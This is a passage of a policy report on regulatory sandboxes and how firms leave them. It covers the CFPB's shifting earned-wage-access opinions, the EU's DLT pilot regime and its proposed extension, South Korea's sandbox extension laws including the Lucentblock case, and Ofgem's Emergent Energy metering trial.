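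After the exit, Payactiv had no special protection, and the general rule was unsettled. The 2020 opinion still stood, and any provider could rely on it if its service was free and met the other conditions. By dropping its access fees, Payactiv moved closer to meeting those conditions. The CFPB promised to issue further guidance soon on what counted as credit, but it took two years to propose any.

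### When is an early payday a loan?

The CFPB's position has changed repeatedly since 2020:

| Date | What the CFPB did | President in office |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Advised that free, employer-linked services meeting set conditions are not credit | Trump |
| July 2024 | Proposed treating all earned wage access as credit | Biden |
| January 2025 | Withdrew the 2020 opinion without adopting the 2024 proposal | Biden |
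| May 2025 | Withdrew both the 2020 opinion and the January document that had rescinded it | Trump |
| December 2025 | Advised that a wider group of services is not credit, and formally dropped the 2024 proposal | Trump |

The argument depends on the meaning of "debt". Federal rules define credit as a right to defer payment of a debt, but do not define debt. In its December 2025 opinion, *Truth in Lending (Regulation Z); Non-application to Earned Wage Access Products*, the CFPB used a legal dictionary from 1968, the year of the Truth in Lending Act, which defines a debt as a sum one person owes another. The CFPB reasoned that the worker owes nothing, because a qualifying provider pays out no more than payroll records show the worker has already earned and recovers the money only through the next payroll. If a worker draws $100 and a court order then takes so much of the paycheck that only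 $60 is left, the provider loses $40 and may not pursue the worker, sell the shortfall to a debt collector or report it to a credit bureau. The provider also may not check the worker's creditworthiness beforehand.

The CFPB had argued the opposite under its previous leadership. In the 2024 proposal it read "debt" broadly enough to include any obligation to repay, and pointed out that lenders often collect real debts through payroll. In January 2025 it added that these services resemble loans in a way the 2020 opinion had left out, because the worker receives money and the provider recovers it from the worker's wages. In December the CFPB answered that people also receive money from sales and from their employers, and that the deduction only prevents a worker from being paid twice for the same hours. The disagreement is therefore about whether a deduction counts as repayment when the provider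 has no claim on the worker if the deduction fails.

The December opinion covers more products than the 2020 one. Services sold directly to workers can now qualify if they use payroll data and payroll deductions, and a fee no longer disqualifies a service. In 2021 a group of 96 organisations and academics had criticised the 2020 opinion, arguing partly that the definition of credit has nothing to do with price. They wanted the CFPB to treat the services as credit, Consumer Finance Monitor reported. The CFPB accepted the point about price but used it to exempt paid services as well as free ones. On that reasoning, Payactiv's old $1 fee would not have made its product a loan.

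### Test evidence or new leadership

The timing suggests that the CFPB's policy changed because its leadership did. The agency exempted services under Trump, moved to regulate them under Biden and exempted them again after Trump returned. It withdrew the 2020 opinion five days before the change of president. In May 2025, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) revoked many documents at once, not just those about wages. These included one document favourable to the industry and one unfavourable to it.

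The CFPB made little use of Payactiv's 18 months under the order in its December opinion, which mentions the approval in a footnote on the history. It based its argument that the services are not credit on definitions, earlier regulatory statements and state law, and gave no data on how Payactiv's customers fared. Other evidence may have had some influence. The CFPB had received nearly 150,000 comments from individual consumers on the 2024 proposal, and it cited the growing overlap between the two types of service as a reason to cover both. That overlap helps to explain why the new opinion is broader than the old one, but not why the CFPB changed its position.

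The general rule thus reached the same conclusion as Payactiv's order, and every qualifying firm can use it. It still fails the test for regulatory learning, because the CFPB did not base it on what happened under the order. The rule also did not make Payactiv's exemption permanent, because the exemption had ended more than three years earlier.

The new opinion may not settle whether earned-wage services are credit. Several federal courts have held that particular services are, according to *CFPB Restores and Enhances 2020 Interpretation*, an analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Those courts relied largely on the reasoning of the 2024 proposal, which the CFPB never finalised and has now withdrawn. States also disagree. The CFPB writes that most states that have legislated on the question do not regulate the services as credit. It cites laws in Kansas, Missouri, South Carolina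 and Utah but does not list the exceptions. California's financial regulator has adopted rules that class these advances as loans, and in April 2025 New York's attorney general sued two providers, DailyPay and MoneyLion, alleging that they made illegal loans. The CFPB's opinion interprets only one federal regulation, so a provider that satisfies it can still be a lender under state law.

### The CFPB's no-action and sandbox policies today

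The CFPB schemes that the two firms left have been unstable too. The CFPB set up its no-action policy in 2016, then revised it and added the sandbox in 2019. Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Sandboxes at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025) counts only ten letters and similar orders from the office that ran the revised programmes. Both policies lapsed on 30 September 2022. According to ICBA's *CFPB Ending No Action Letter Sandbox Policies* (2022), the CFPB's stated reasons were that the policies had not produced innovation that benefited consumers and were not transparent enough.

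On 8 January 2025 the CFPB brought both policies back, as Mayer Brown's *New Action on No-Action Letters* (2025) describes. The new conditions for sandbox approvals respond to the two exits. The CFPB would no longer approve only one firm on a topic and would invite that firm's competitors to apply. Firms could not advertise an approval. Approvals would last two years but end automatically if the firm materially changed its product, unless the CFPB had agreed to an amendment. The agency justified the rule on product changes by accusing earlier participants of "bait-and-switch" tactics, in which they negotiated terms and then altered the product. The accusation fits Payactiv poorly, because the company describes its change as removing a fee.

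Automatic termination would make matters worse for a product like Upstart's. A model with a major new version every eight months could need two or three amendments during a two-year approval. If the CFPB spent as long on each one as it did on Upstart's variables in 2022, the firm would have to delay its updates or lose its protection.

The CFPB withdrew the new sandbox policy on 12 May 2025, four months after issuing it. In its December 2025 opinion on earned wages, the agency wrote that it expected to reissue a sandbox policy shortly and suggested that providers unsure of their status apply under it. A year later, it does not appear to have reissued one.

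## The EU pilot for blockchain securities markets: a temporary regime proposed for extension

The CFPB could withdraw its sandbox policy on its own authority, but the EU set up its pilot for blockchain securities markets by law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/858* (2022), which has applied since March 2023, sets how long a firm may take part and what it must do before it leaves. The first firm to get permission could keep it until October 2030, but the European Commission has already proposed removing the time limit.

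### What the pilot allows

When someone buys a share, a trading venue matches the buyer with a seller. A central securities depository then settles the trade by moving the share to the buyer and the cash to the seller, usually within two days. Distributed ledger technology (DLT), which includes blockchains, can combine these steps by recording the sale and the change of ownership almost at once. EU law is written for separate institutions and conventional accounts, so a platform that worked this way would break several rules.

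Under the pilot, a firm can run a DLT trading venue, a DLT settlement system or a combination of the two. The firm applies to its national regulator, which can exempt it from rules listed in the regulation. A trading venue may let ordinary investors trade directly instead of through a broker. It may also stop sending transaction reports if it keeps the same records and gives the regulator direct access to them. A settlement system may do without conventional securities accounts, and may take payment in e-money tokens where central bank money is not available on a ledger. It may also operate without settlement finality, the legal protection that stops a completed transfer from being undone if a participant goes bankrupt.

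An operator that wants an exemption must show that its use of DLT justifies the exemption, and the regulator can require a substitute safeguard. For example, the Czech depository CSD Prague obtained an exemption from the rule on keeping clients' assets separate. In return, it records each owner's holdings individually on the ledger.

The pilot also limits the size of the market. A platform may list only shares in companies worth less than €500 million, simple bonds from issues of less than €1 billion, and units in funds that manage less than €500 million. It may not add a security that would bring the total value on the platform to €6 billion. Rising prices can still push the total higher, but the operator must start moving its business out of the pilot if the total reaches €9 billion.

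If a platform loses a customer's money or securities, the operator owes the customer their market value unless it can prove that an outside event beyond its control caused the loss. The operator must also give its regulator at least four months' notice of any material change to its business plan, and the regulator can then require a new application.

### How the pilot was meant to end

A permission lasts up to six years. According to the regulation's preamble, this gives an operator time to build a viable business and then either close or move to whatever rules follow the pilot.

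Each operator must publish a transition strategy explaining how it would shrink, close or move to conventional systems if it outgrew the caps, lost its permission or went out of business, and how it would treat its customers. CSD Prague, for instance, would transfer securities to its conventional register or issue paper certificates. An operator that has no ordinary licence for the same work, and does not plan to seek one, must try to find a licensed firm to take over its business. It has five years to make this arrangement. Conventional depositories must answer such a request within three months and may not refuse just to protect their market share.

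The end of the pilot as a whole is less clear. The regulation told the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national securities regulators, to review the pilot by 24 March 2026. The Commission then had three months to report on five options:

- extend the pilot by up to three years
- open it to other kinds of securities
- amend it
- make it permanent by changing the ordinary financial laws
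- terminate it, along with every permission

The European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble that parallel regimes for DLT and conventional markets would be undesirable. If the pilot succeeded, they wanted "a single coherent framework".

The regulation states no end date for the pilot, but an option to extend it "for a further period" implies that there is one. Permissions are valid only while the pilot lasts, so a firm that obtained one in 2026 could not tell whether its permission would last six years or only until 2029, when a three-year extension would run out.

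### Three operators and no trading

ESMA (2025) delivered its review in June 2025, nine months before the deadline. By the end of May, 26 months after the pilot opened, national regulators had authorised three operators:

| Operator | What it runs | Permission granted | Activity to 31 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSD Prague (Czech Republic) | Settlement system | October 2024 | Six share issues worth €11.9 million and one debt issue worth €401 |
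| 21X (Germany) | Trading and settlement | December 2024 | One debt issue worth up to $500 million |
| 360X (Germany) | Trading venue | April 2025 | Not yet open |

Companies had issued securities on these platforms, but investors had not traded any. CSD Prague had been authorised for less than eight months, and 21X had been open for ten days. If ESMA had waited until its deadline, it could have studied a record from CSD Prague more than twice as long.

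360X requested no exemptions. Its venue matches trades on a conventional system, and Clearstream, a licensed depository, records the securities on its own ledger. So only two of the three operators were using the exemptions the pilot was designed to test.

### Did the end date keep firms away?

The argument that the pilot's temporary status deterred firms goes back to ESMA's *DLT Pilot Regime Implementation* (2024), a letter written when the pilot was a year old and had four applicants but no authorised operators. ESMA called uncertainty about the pilot's duration a "major source of hesitation" for potential applicants, and asked the Commission to say publicly that the pilot would continue beyond 2029. The Commission reassured ESMA, but a year later ESMA still thought the uncertainty might be discouraging larger firms. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, writes that the six-year limit on permissions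 stopped some firms from even considering the pilot.

Suppose a platform costs €40 million to build and then earns €10 million a year, breaking even after four years. If its permission runs for the full six years from March 2026, it makes a profit of €20 million. If the pilot ends in March 2029, after only three years, it loses €10 million. An investor who thinks the two outcomes equally likely expects a gain of €5 million, which is a poor return on a risky €40 million investment.

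In this example, a guaranteed six years would make the platform worth building. The investor holds back because they don't know which end date applies and would have no permanent rules to move to afterwards. ESMA also pointed out in its review that a platform that outgrows the caps has to wind down, because the pilot offers it no lasting way to continue. A right to convert to an ordinary licence would address this, as would South Korea's approach of letting exemptions continue until the law is amended.

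There is only weak evidence that the pilot's duration decided whether firms applied. ESMA did not count the firms that stayed away because of it, and potential applicants have an interest in asking for longer permissions. According to the 2025 review, several potential applicants named the pilot's rigid caps as the main deterrent. No operator had come near the €6 billion total limit, but the limits on individual securities ruled out large companies from the start. The pilot also excludes structured products, such as notes whose value depends on another asset, which Taylor Wessing says make up most securities issued on blockchains.

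Firms also struggled to arrange payment. Central bank money was not available on the platforms' ledgers, and issuers of e-money tokens could not apply for authorisation under the EU's new crypto rules until mid-2024. 360X paused its application until it found a settlement system that complied with the law.

Some firms have joined or applied despite the time limit. Three more applications were under assessment in mid-2025, and Boerse Stuttgart Group, which runs stock exchanges, has since received permission for trading and settlement, according to Asset Servicing Times' *Boerse Stuttgart Group receives DLT TSS licence*. These firms may expect lawmakers to lift the limit before it affects them. The end date probably discouraged some applicants, but removing it would not have solved the problems with caps and payment.

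### The case against permanence so soon

ESMA recommended making the pilot permanent in law and removing the six-year limit. It also acknowledged that it had not formally assessed the impact of its proposals and lacked the evidence to judge the pilot's risks and effectiveness.

The operators had reported no investor losses, market abuse or cyberattacks, but this means little because nobody had traded. The exemptions that could do most harm let ordinary investors trade directly and let trades settle without the usual protection in bankruptcy. Any faults in them are likely to show up only once many people are trading or a participant fails.

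ESMA argued that making the pilot permanent, while keeping it experimental and protecting investors, would attract more firms and so produce the missing evidence. This is a good argument for giving firms more time, but a fixed term of, say, ten years could serve the same purpose and would keep a deadline for justifying the exemptions. Without a deadline, anyone who wanted to end the exemptions would have to persuade lawmakers to act against firms that had invested in reliance on them. One such firm, 21X (2025), welcomed ESMA's report as matching its "long-standing advocacy".

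Other institutions may also come to depend on the pilot. Basis Desk's *ECB Approves DLT Assets as Eurosystem Collateral* (2026), which the news site labels as AI-generated, reports that in November 2026 the European Central Bank agreed to accept securities issued on pilot platforms as collateral from June 2027, if they are connected to its settlement system. Banks could then borrow from the central bank against these securities, so closing the pilot would affect banks as well as platforms.

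### What the Commission proposed

The Commission published its reform on 4 December 2025, as part of a larger package on EU capital markets. A discussion paper for national officials, the Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026), and Taylor Wessing's analysis describe the main changes:

| Rule | Current pilot | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Securities allowed | Smaller shares, simple bonds and some funds | All financial instruments, with no caps on individual securities |
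| Total value at which new listings must stop | €6 billion | €100 billion, counted across a corporate group |
| Total value at which an operator must start to leave | €9 billion | €150 billion |
| Length of a permission | Up to six years | No limit |
| Exemptions | From listed rules only | From further rules too, after a non-binding opinion from ESMA |
| ESMA's interim reports | Every year | Every two years |
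| ESMA's full review | By March 2026 | By March 2030 |

The proposal would also admit crypto companies that run trading platforms, and create simplified rules for smaller settlement operators, with stricter requirements as they grew. At €8 billion, an operator would have to tell its regulator whether it planned to move to the pilot's regular rules. At €10 billion it would need half the capital that EU law requires of a conventional depository, and at €15 billion the full amount. Phasing in the requirements would make growth less disruptive than it is under the present rule, which requires an operator that reaches €9 billion to start leaving the pilot.

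The caps on total value would rise nearly seventeenfold, although no operator was close to the old caps when ESMA reviewed the pilot. An operator that stayed below €150 billion could keep its exemptions indefinitely. It would still need a transition strategy, but would have to use it only if it outgrew the pilot, lost its permission or closed. Of the endings described for the hypothetical firm Tarn, this is closest to the one in which special terms become permanent, except that any eligible firm could apply for the same terms.

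By 2030 the Commission would have to decide whether to move the pilot's rules into the ordinary financial laws. Taylor Wessing considers this a weaker step than ESMA had advised, though ESMA wrote that it was not yet clear whether the long-term answer was to amend the ordinary laws or keep a separate permanent regime for DLT. The parallel regimes that the 2022 preamble called undesirable would continue at least until the Commission's decision. ESMA would also publish interim reports half as often during the years that are supposed to supply the evidence for that decision.

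The Commission made the proposal more because few firms applied than because of anything that happened on a platform. It has learned something about designing a pilot, but the pilot has so far produced little evidence on whether conventional markets need the rules it waives.

### The Council and Parliament in late 2026

The reform needs the agreement of the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament. In their first views, given in early 2026, governments broadly supported higher caps and a wider range of securities, but several had reservations about letting regulators grant exemptions from rules not listed in the law. Governments also disagreed about how long the pilot should last. Some argued that keeping the "pilot" label for longer could discourage investment, and asked for a clearer path to permanent rules. Others wanted to keep the pilot experimental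 because the technology and the market were still changing. Removing the time limit on permissions would therefore still leave firms unsure what rules would apply after 2030.

The Council agreed its position on the whole package on 9 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Savings and investments union*, 2026), and talks then moved to the Parliament (The Brussels Times, *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment*, 2026). The most contentious part of the package is who supervises large exchanges and depositories. The Council would transfer some of this supervision from national regulators to ESMA. Mulder (2026), in the public-affairs firm newsletter *EU Friday*, complains that governments weakened the plan by giving national authorities a way to pause most of ESMA's new decisions.

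That dispute has little to do with blockchains, but it could delay the pilot's reform because the same package covers both. In June, Taylor Wessing expected a final agreement by the end of 2027. The six-year limit still applies until a new law takes effect.

### The UK's staged alternative

The Bank of England and the FCA jointly run the Digital Securities Sandbox, the UK's counterpart to the EU pilot. They can set aside detailed rules case by case. The law firm Taylor Wessing thinks this flexibility partly inspired the Commission's proposal on exemptions. ESMA warned that this approach might be harder to use in Europe, where 30 national regulators could treat similar firms differently.

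The UK plans to move firms to permanent rules in stages, allowing them to grow larger as they meet stricter requirements. This would give successful platforms a route out of the temporary regime, which the EU pilot lacks, without making the sandbox itself permanent. But the plan works only if the permanent rules are ready when firms reach the last stage. If the rules are late, the UK will have to choose between closing platforms that work and extending their special terms.

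## South Korea: exemptions that continue until the law is amended

In 2021, South Korea's National Assembly addressed the problem of late rules by giving financial firms the right to request a rule change before their exemptions ran out. If the responsible authority agrees to change the rule, the firm can keep operating in the meantime. This extension lasts at most 18 months in finance, but in information technology it lasts until the amendment is complete.

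### Two years, two more, then stop

The financial sandbox opened on 1 April 2019 under a special law, which Ahn, Lee and Choi explain article by article in *South Korea*. The Financial Services Commission (FSC), the main financial regulator, can designate a product as an "innovative financial service" and exempt it from any of 34 laws that would otherwise block it. A designation lasts up to two years. The FSC can renew it once, for up to two more years, if the firm applies at least three months before it expires and gives a reason.

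Under the original law, a firm lost its special status when its sandbox period ended and had to stop the service immediately unless it had already obtained a full licence. But many products were in the sandbox because no existing licence fitted them. Those products could continue only if the law was amended, and firms had no right to request an amendment. Park Sun-mi reports in *Innovative Financial Companies Can Also Request Regulatory Improvements* that only the committee that reviewed sandbox applications could recommend one.

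A firm could therefore run a safe and popular service for four years and still have to close it because legislators had not acted. In December 2020 the Office for Government Policy Coordination, which oversees the sandboxes for the prime minister, published a survey of 229 approved firms. Moon, in *Government*, reports that 92% were satisfied with the scheme, but firms also worried about staying in business. The office replied that a bill was before the National Assembly.

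No firm had used up its four years at that point, because the oldest exemptions dated from early 2019. The legislature changed the exit terms before anyone could see how many services would have closed at the original deadline, or how many amendments the deadline would have prompted in time.

### How a financial firm gets more time

The amended law took effect on 21 July 2021. According to the Financial Services Commission's *Government Approves Revised Law to Support Innovative Financial Services* (2021), the firm first asks the FSC or another responsible authority to change the rule, at least three months before its exemption expires. The authority must then put the request to a committee and decide whether the change is needed. If it decides to amend the rule, the exemption remains in force until the new rule takes effect. The firm initially gets six more months, with up to two extensions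 of six months each.

Six services that the FSC renewed in September 2021 show how the periods add up. One was a Hana Card debit card that draws on prepaid reward points. The six services started on 2 October 2019, and the renewal extended them to 1 October 2023, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC Issues 2-YR Extension of Designation on Six 'Innovative Financial Services'* (2021). To continue a service beyond that date under the new procedure, its operator would have had to request a rule change by about 1 July 2023. If the FSC had agreed, the service could have continued until about 1 April 2025, five and a half years after it started.

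If the authority refuses, the old deadline stays in place. The same is true if it promises an amendment but fails to deliver, because the exemption ends after the 18 months even if the amendment is still pending in the National Assembly. The financial law reduced the risk that an exemption would expire before the law was amended, but did not eliminate it.

Both large companies and start-ups use the procedure. Naver, which runs the country's biggest search engine, has a payment service that lets customers buy goods and pay up to 300,000 won (about $210) a month later. Without an exemption, the service could count as an unlicensed credit card business. Asia Economy's *Financial Authorities Accept Request to Improve Regulation on Naver Pay* reports that Naver's finance arm asked for a rule change so that the service could continue after its designation expired, and that the authorities agreed.

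### Different limits for technology and industry

South Korea has several sandboxes, including one for finance, each with its own law and ministry. Kim Hyo-jin notes in *Will the Revised Financial Innovation Act to be Enforced Next Month Serve* that in mid-2021 five sandbox laws all allowed exemptions of two years, with a possible two-year extension. These laws have since diverged.

The technology and industry laws provide for two kinds of permission. A test exemption suspends a rule so that a firm can find out whether its product is safe. A temporary permit lets a firm sell its product under relaxed conditions until proper rules exist. Test exemptions made up 81% of approvals across all the sandboxes in early 2020.

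For information and communications technology (ICT), a 2022 amendment lets a firm exchange its test exemption for a temporary permit that lasts until the law is changed. Cha describes the steps in *Ministry of Science and ICT Enhances Effectiveness of ICT Regulatory Sandbox*. The firm asks for a rule change, and the ministry responsible for the rule reviews the test results and reports to the sandbox committee. If the committee finds that the product is safe and the law needs changing, the ministry must start work on amending the law at once, and the firm can then get the permit. A separate Regulatory Reform Committee handles disagreements.

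A firm cannot convert if another law clearly prohibits its product. It has to stop when its test exemption ends, even if the test went well, whereas a business in a legal grey area can continue indefinitely. This excludes some of the firms that most need an exemption.

The industry ministry introduced a similar conversion by decree in September 2021, for firms that could prove their product was safe, as Kwon, in *'Regulatory Sandbox' Temporary Approval Introduced*, reports. Asia Economy's *Regulatory Sandbox Accelerated and Startup Criteria Eased* describes longer periods that apply from 2026:

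| Sandbox | Ordinary maximum | What happens if the rule change is late |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2 + 2 years | Up to 18 more months, if the authority has agreed to the change |
| ICT | 2 + 2 years | A temporary permit lasts until the amendment is complete, unless another law prohibits the product |
| Industry, test exemptions | 4 + 2 years from 2026 | The exemption continues if the new law is slow to take effect |
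| Industry, temporary permits | 3 + 2 years from 2026 | The permit continues on the same condition |

The 2026 changes also require ministries to finish amending the rules before a firm's exemption ends. Previously, they only had to start. But since the firm can keep operating if the new rules are late, the deadline puts little pressure on the ministry. Asia Economy mentions no penalty for missing it.

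### Mobile notices, four years on

The first ICT services to get an open-ended extension were a system for sending official notices by phone and a website for comparing scrap-car prices. In February 2019 the telecoms company KT and the payments company KakaoPay received temporary permits to deliver notices about pensions, tax and disaster relief, which public bodies had previously sent by post. Lim's *Extension of Regulatory Exemptions for Mobile Electronic Notifications* reports that 403 institutions had used such services to send 300 million notices by the end of 2022.

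The government had promised new rules early on. Lee Kwangho's *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions* lists mobile notices among 64 projects for which ministries were preparing changes in April 2020. In early 2023 the Korea Communications Commission was still revising its standards for the agencies that verify people's identities, so the sandbox committee extended the two permits until that work was finished.

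Stopping a service on that scale would have inconvenienced many people without making anyone safer, which is a strong argument for the extension. The scrap-car website was much smaller, with 1,416 transactions in almost four years, but it received the same open-ended term. The transport ministry had agreed that the website needed a change in the law but had not yet begun to make it. When an extension depends only on a ministry's intention to amend the law, a service that few people would miss can get the same term as one that hundreds of public bodies rely on.

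### How many rules changed

By April 2020, after 15 months, the government had approved 227 projects across all the sandboxes. It had completed rule changes for nine of them and part of the changes for another 18. One change allowed trainees to use virtual-reality simulators when qualifying to drive construction machinery. Another permitted four food colourings for printing pictures on coffee. Such changes apply to every firm, and the government attributed them to the sandbox. They were relatively easy to make because ministries used decrees and notices, which did not need a vote in the National Assembly.

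In December 2021 the government counted 617 approvals, of which 351 had reached the market and 125 had led to completed rule changes (Asia Economy's *KCCI and Office for Government Policy Coordination Hold 'Sandbox Entrepreneurs and Experts*). By July 2024 there were 1,266 approvals and apparently 308 rule changes (Asia Economy's *Operation of Private Mediation Body to Resolve Regulatory Sandbox 'Delays in Review'*), or about one rule change for every four approvals.

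The ratio is hard to interpret because the government seems to have changed what it counts. Asia Economy's *4 Years of Regulatory Sandbox Implementation* reports that in February 2023 Han Duck-soo, then prime minister, spoke of more than 80 completed improvements, fewer than the 125 from 14 months earlier. His figure may be a count of amended rules and the earlier one a count of projects that benefited, which could be higher because a single amendment can help several firms. He may also have left out changes made after a test had ended.

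More recent figures cover single sandboxes. Startup Alliance counted 1,035 financial designations in FSC data up to 28 January 2026, about five times as many as the UK's FCA has accepted in a decade. Only 404 of these services had launched. According to Venture Square's *Startup Alliance publishes report analyzing 1,035 innovative financial services*, banks and other financial institutions held 79% of the designations and start-ups 10%. Start-ups and small technology firms had a much larger share at first. Lee reports in DigitalToday that fintech firms made up 56% of those designated in 2019 and 7% in 2025.

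*Care Robots* (Yun, 2026) reports that new approvals in the ICT sandbox fell from 51 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, with only eight in the first seven months of 2026. For the regional "regulatory free zones", *Completion of 3 Regulatory Improvements and 4 Temporary Permits* (Financial News, 2025) reports a single round of decisions in July 2025, which led to three rule changes and four temporary permits for firms.

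The published totals do not include the number of exemptions still in force or the number of services that closed because their time ran out. The second number is needed to judge whether the 2021 amendment worked. By March 2026 the FSC credited the financial sandbox with 6.23 trillion won of investment and 4,794 jobs, though some of that would probably have come without it.

### Lucentblock: the law changed and the pioneer lost

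Lucentblock, a Daejeon start-up, let people buy and trade small shares in buildings. The FSC designated its platform in April 2021, along with six participating trust companies (Lee Kwangho, in *Financial Services Commission Allows Kookmin Bank's Budget Phone Service 'Liiv M'*). The platform attracted around 500,000 users. The Korea Times' *Nextrade, Korea Exchange consortia win nod for STO platforms* (2026) puts its cumulative transactions at 300 billion won ($207 million). A month earlier, The Korea Times (2026) had reported 30 billion won of assets issued and distributed. The 300 billion figure may include repeated trades in the same shares, or one of the figures may be an error.

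Lucentblock's ordinary four years of exemption would have ended in about April 2025. Yun reports that the permanent rules were late and that the company had to extend its exemption to keep operating. If it received the full 18-month extension, it could continue until about October 2026.

In September 2025 the FSC announced a new licence for platforms that trade fractional investments, to replace the sandbox exemption (Financial Services Commission's *FSC Plans to Issue New License for Fractional Investment Trading Platform Services* (2025)). Three groups competed for it, led by the Korea Exchange, which runs the main stock market; Nextrade, a newer trading venue; and Lucentblock. On 13 February 2026 the FSC gave preliminary approval to the groups led by the Korea Exchange and Nextrade.

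According to Jin, in *Lucentblock rebuts FSC assessment criteria*, Lucentblock would have to suspend trading once a new exchange received final approval, and might switch to issuing investments. Two of the endings described for the hypothetical firm Tarn therefore occurred together, because the rule changed for the whole market and the firm that had tested the product faced having to stop.

Lucentblock's chief executive, Huh Se-young, accuses Nextrade of obtaining confidential business plans and technical information while discussing a possible investment, then itself applying for the licence. The FSC made Nextrade's approval conditional, and will suspend its review of the full licence if the competition authority opens an investigation. Lucentblock also disputes part of the FSC's assessment, including the size of its largest shareholder's stake.

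The FSC holds that sandbox experience guarantees neither a licence nor exclusive rights. Park Ju-yeon reports in *Fractional investment license mentioned by President Lee* that a proposal to let sandbox platforms continue automatically was dropped during earlier debates on the law. The FSC also argued that the new exchanges would be open markets for many issuers and products, while the sandbox had allowed only a limited channel. A firm that can run a small platform safely may not be able to run a large one, so a separate assessment is reasonable.

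Other sandbox start-ups had joined the two winning groups, and some of them objected to special treatment for Lucentblock, a complaint that Financial News' *Delay in Licensing Tokenized Securities Exchanges* (2026) describes as one of "reverse discrimination". Automatic conversion to a licence would have rewarded Lucentblock at the expense of others that had found partners and competed for one. Startup Alliance asks regulators to publish clear criteria and their reasons for excluding any firm that did well in its test, rather than to grant licences automatically. This would have helped Lucentblock, which had built its business without knowing what it would later have to prove.

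### What could a competitor do?

A firm without an exemption can apply for its own. This worked for mobile notices, which eight companies offered by early 2023. Applying has also become easier. Since April 2025, an ICT product similar to an approved one goes to a smaller committee, and ministries have 15 days to comment instead of 30, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. In finance, firms can apply in quarterly windows (Park, Hong and colleagues, *Fintech 2026*, 2026).

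Yun reports criticism that the ICT sandbox now repeatedly approves the same kinds of business, such as urban storage units and electronic voting for redevelopment projects. But repeated approvals are competitors' main protection against unequal treatment. They are also a sign that the rule should change, because a ministry that has granted the same exemption many times has little reason to keep making firms apply for it.

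Another option is to launch without an exemption and argue that the law does not forbid the product. Naver did this with card payments to individual sellers, saying its lawyers had found no clause that explicitly banned the practice. Several firms had obtained sandbox designations for similar services and had to follow the attached conditions. Asia Economy's *Ambiguous Criteria, Trouble Even If Passed* concludes that only the designated firms were worse off. An exemption is a disadvantage if the regulator lets others do the same thing without one, although a small company could hardly take the legal risk that Naver took.

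Under the 2019 law, a firm that moves from the sandbox to a full licence can get the exclusive right to offer its service for up to two years, and can ask the FSC to warn off imitators. This right was meant to protect small firms from large ones, but it could not help Lucentblock because it begins only after a firm has a licence.

In June 2026 the FSC announced that it would grant exclusive rights to services whose ideas need protection, starting on the day they are designated. This would have given Lucentblock some protection during its test. It would also prevent rivals from obtaining the same exemption, which is currently their best way to enter the market. Financial institutions now hold most designations, so the FSC would have to limit the right to small firms to stop banks from using it against start-ups.

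### A duty to decide or a lasting privilege

One defence of the 2021 amendment is that it obliges the government to respond to test results. Before it, a ministry could ignore a successful test and let the exemption lapse. Now the firm can demand an answer, and the authority must say whether the rule should stay. The extension also puts the burden of delay on the state, which controls the timetable, rather than on the firm and its customers.

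Critics see the extensions as a privilege for firms that entered the sandbox early. Yun cites shared lodging, in which people rent rooms in their homes to travellers. The business model is more than ten years old and can hardly need further testing, yet in September 2026 it still operated under test exemptions because legislation was delayed.

Each view fits a different law. In finance, the 18-month cap prevents an exemption from becoming permanent through delay alone and gives exempted firms a reason to press for a general rule. Lucentblock's exemption did not protect it from better-placed competitors. An ICT permit becomes permanent in practice if the law is never amended. Its holder may even prefer a slow ministry, because a general rule would let competitors enter without the sandbox committee's approval.

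The procedure also makes it easier for a ministry to agree to a request than to refuse it. Refusing closes a business that has customers, while agreeing has no immediate downside and lets the ministry take its time over the amendment. A better arrangement would require the ministry to publish a draft amendment within, say, six months of agreeing, and to give public reasons for each further extension.

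Reviewing rules earlier would also help. According to Lee, the FSC has typically waited until three years and nine months into a designation to review whether a rule should change. That is three months before the four years end, and the last point at which a firm can request a change, so little work has usually been done when the 18-month extension begins. Under the June 2026 plan, the FSC would review services every year and could propose changes after the first year. Its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, acknowledged "institutional limitations" in helping firms move into the regulated financial sector (Kim Hye-min (2026), in *Lee Eog-weon*).

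In August 2026 Prime Minister Han Seong-sook went further and promised to make the revision of laws mandatory as part of a sandbox reform. The government can impose that duty on its ministries, but it cannot oblige the National Assembly to pass a bill. The duty also does not settle which ministry's view prevails when two disagree, which Lee Won-woo, a law professor at Seoul National University, told Yun was the crucial question. A KT phone service approved in May 2026 had waited more than a year to enter the sandbox while ministries resolved their differences.

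## Emergent Energy in Great Britain: a trial that changed the electricity code

Emergent Energy, a small British company that runs private electricity networks in blocks of flats, needed a change to an industry code before it could leave the sandbox. The energy regulator, Ofgem, could approve that change without Parliament, whereas many South Korean firms had to wait for the National Assembly to amend a law. Emergent tested a new metering method under a temporary derogation and then proposed it as a rule for everyone. The rule took effect on 24 September 2024, one day before the derogation would have expired.

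### A right that residents could not easily use

A private network, or microgrid, carries electricity from a building's connection to the public grid to the flats inside. Emergent's networks typically include solar panels and a shared battery. Residents buy electricity from an on-site supplier, such as Emergent or the council that owns the block. The supplier combines the solar power with electricity from the grid. Small on-site suppliers can operate without a licence.

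Since November 2011 these residents have had a legal right to buy electricity from another supplier. But Ofgem's summary of its decision on the new rule, *Balancing and Settlement Code Modification P455*, reports "no evidence that a domestic consumer has switched supplier" since then.

The obstacle was settlement, the process that works out how much electricity each supplier's customers used and what the supplier owes. The rules are in the Balancing and Settlement Code, which a company called Elexon administers. The code required a reading from the building's main meter, where the private network joins the public grid. That meter also records power used by residents who have switched supplier, and their new suppliers report the same power from the residents' own meters. Unless someone corrects the figures, settlement counts this power twice.

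The standard correction is difference metering, which Elexon's *Issue 51 Report* (2013) describes as deducting the outside suppliers' readings from the main meter's. Each outside supplier had to make an agreement with the building's own supplier, hire the same metering agents and use half-hourly readings, which were not yet standard for homes. Ofgem's decision letter, *Balancing and Settlement Code (BSC) P455* (2024), gives the example of a network with 100 homes, 50 of which buy from 20 outside suppliers. All 20 would need these contracts to serve an average of two or three homes each. One major network company said it had never come across a home or small business that bought electricity this way.

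### Two ways to get the same number

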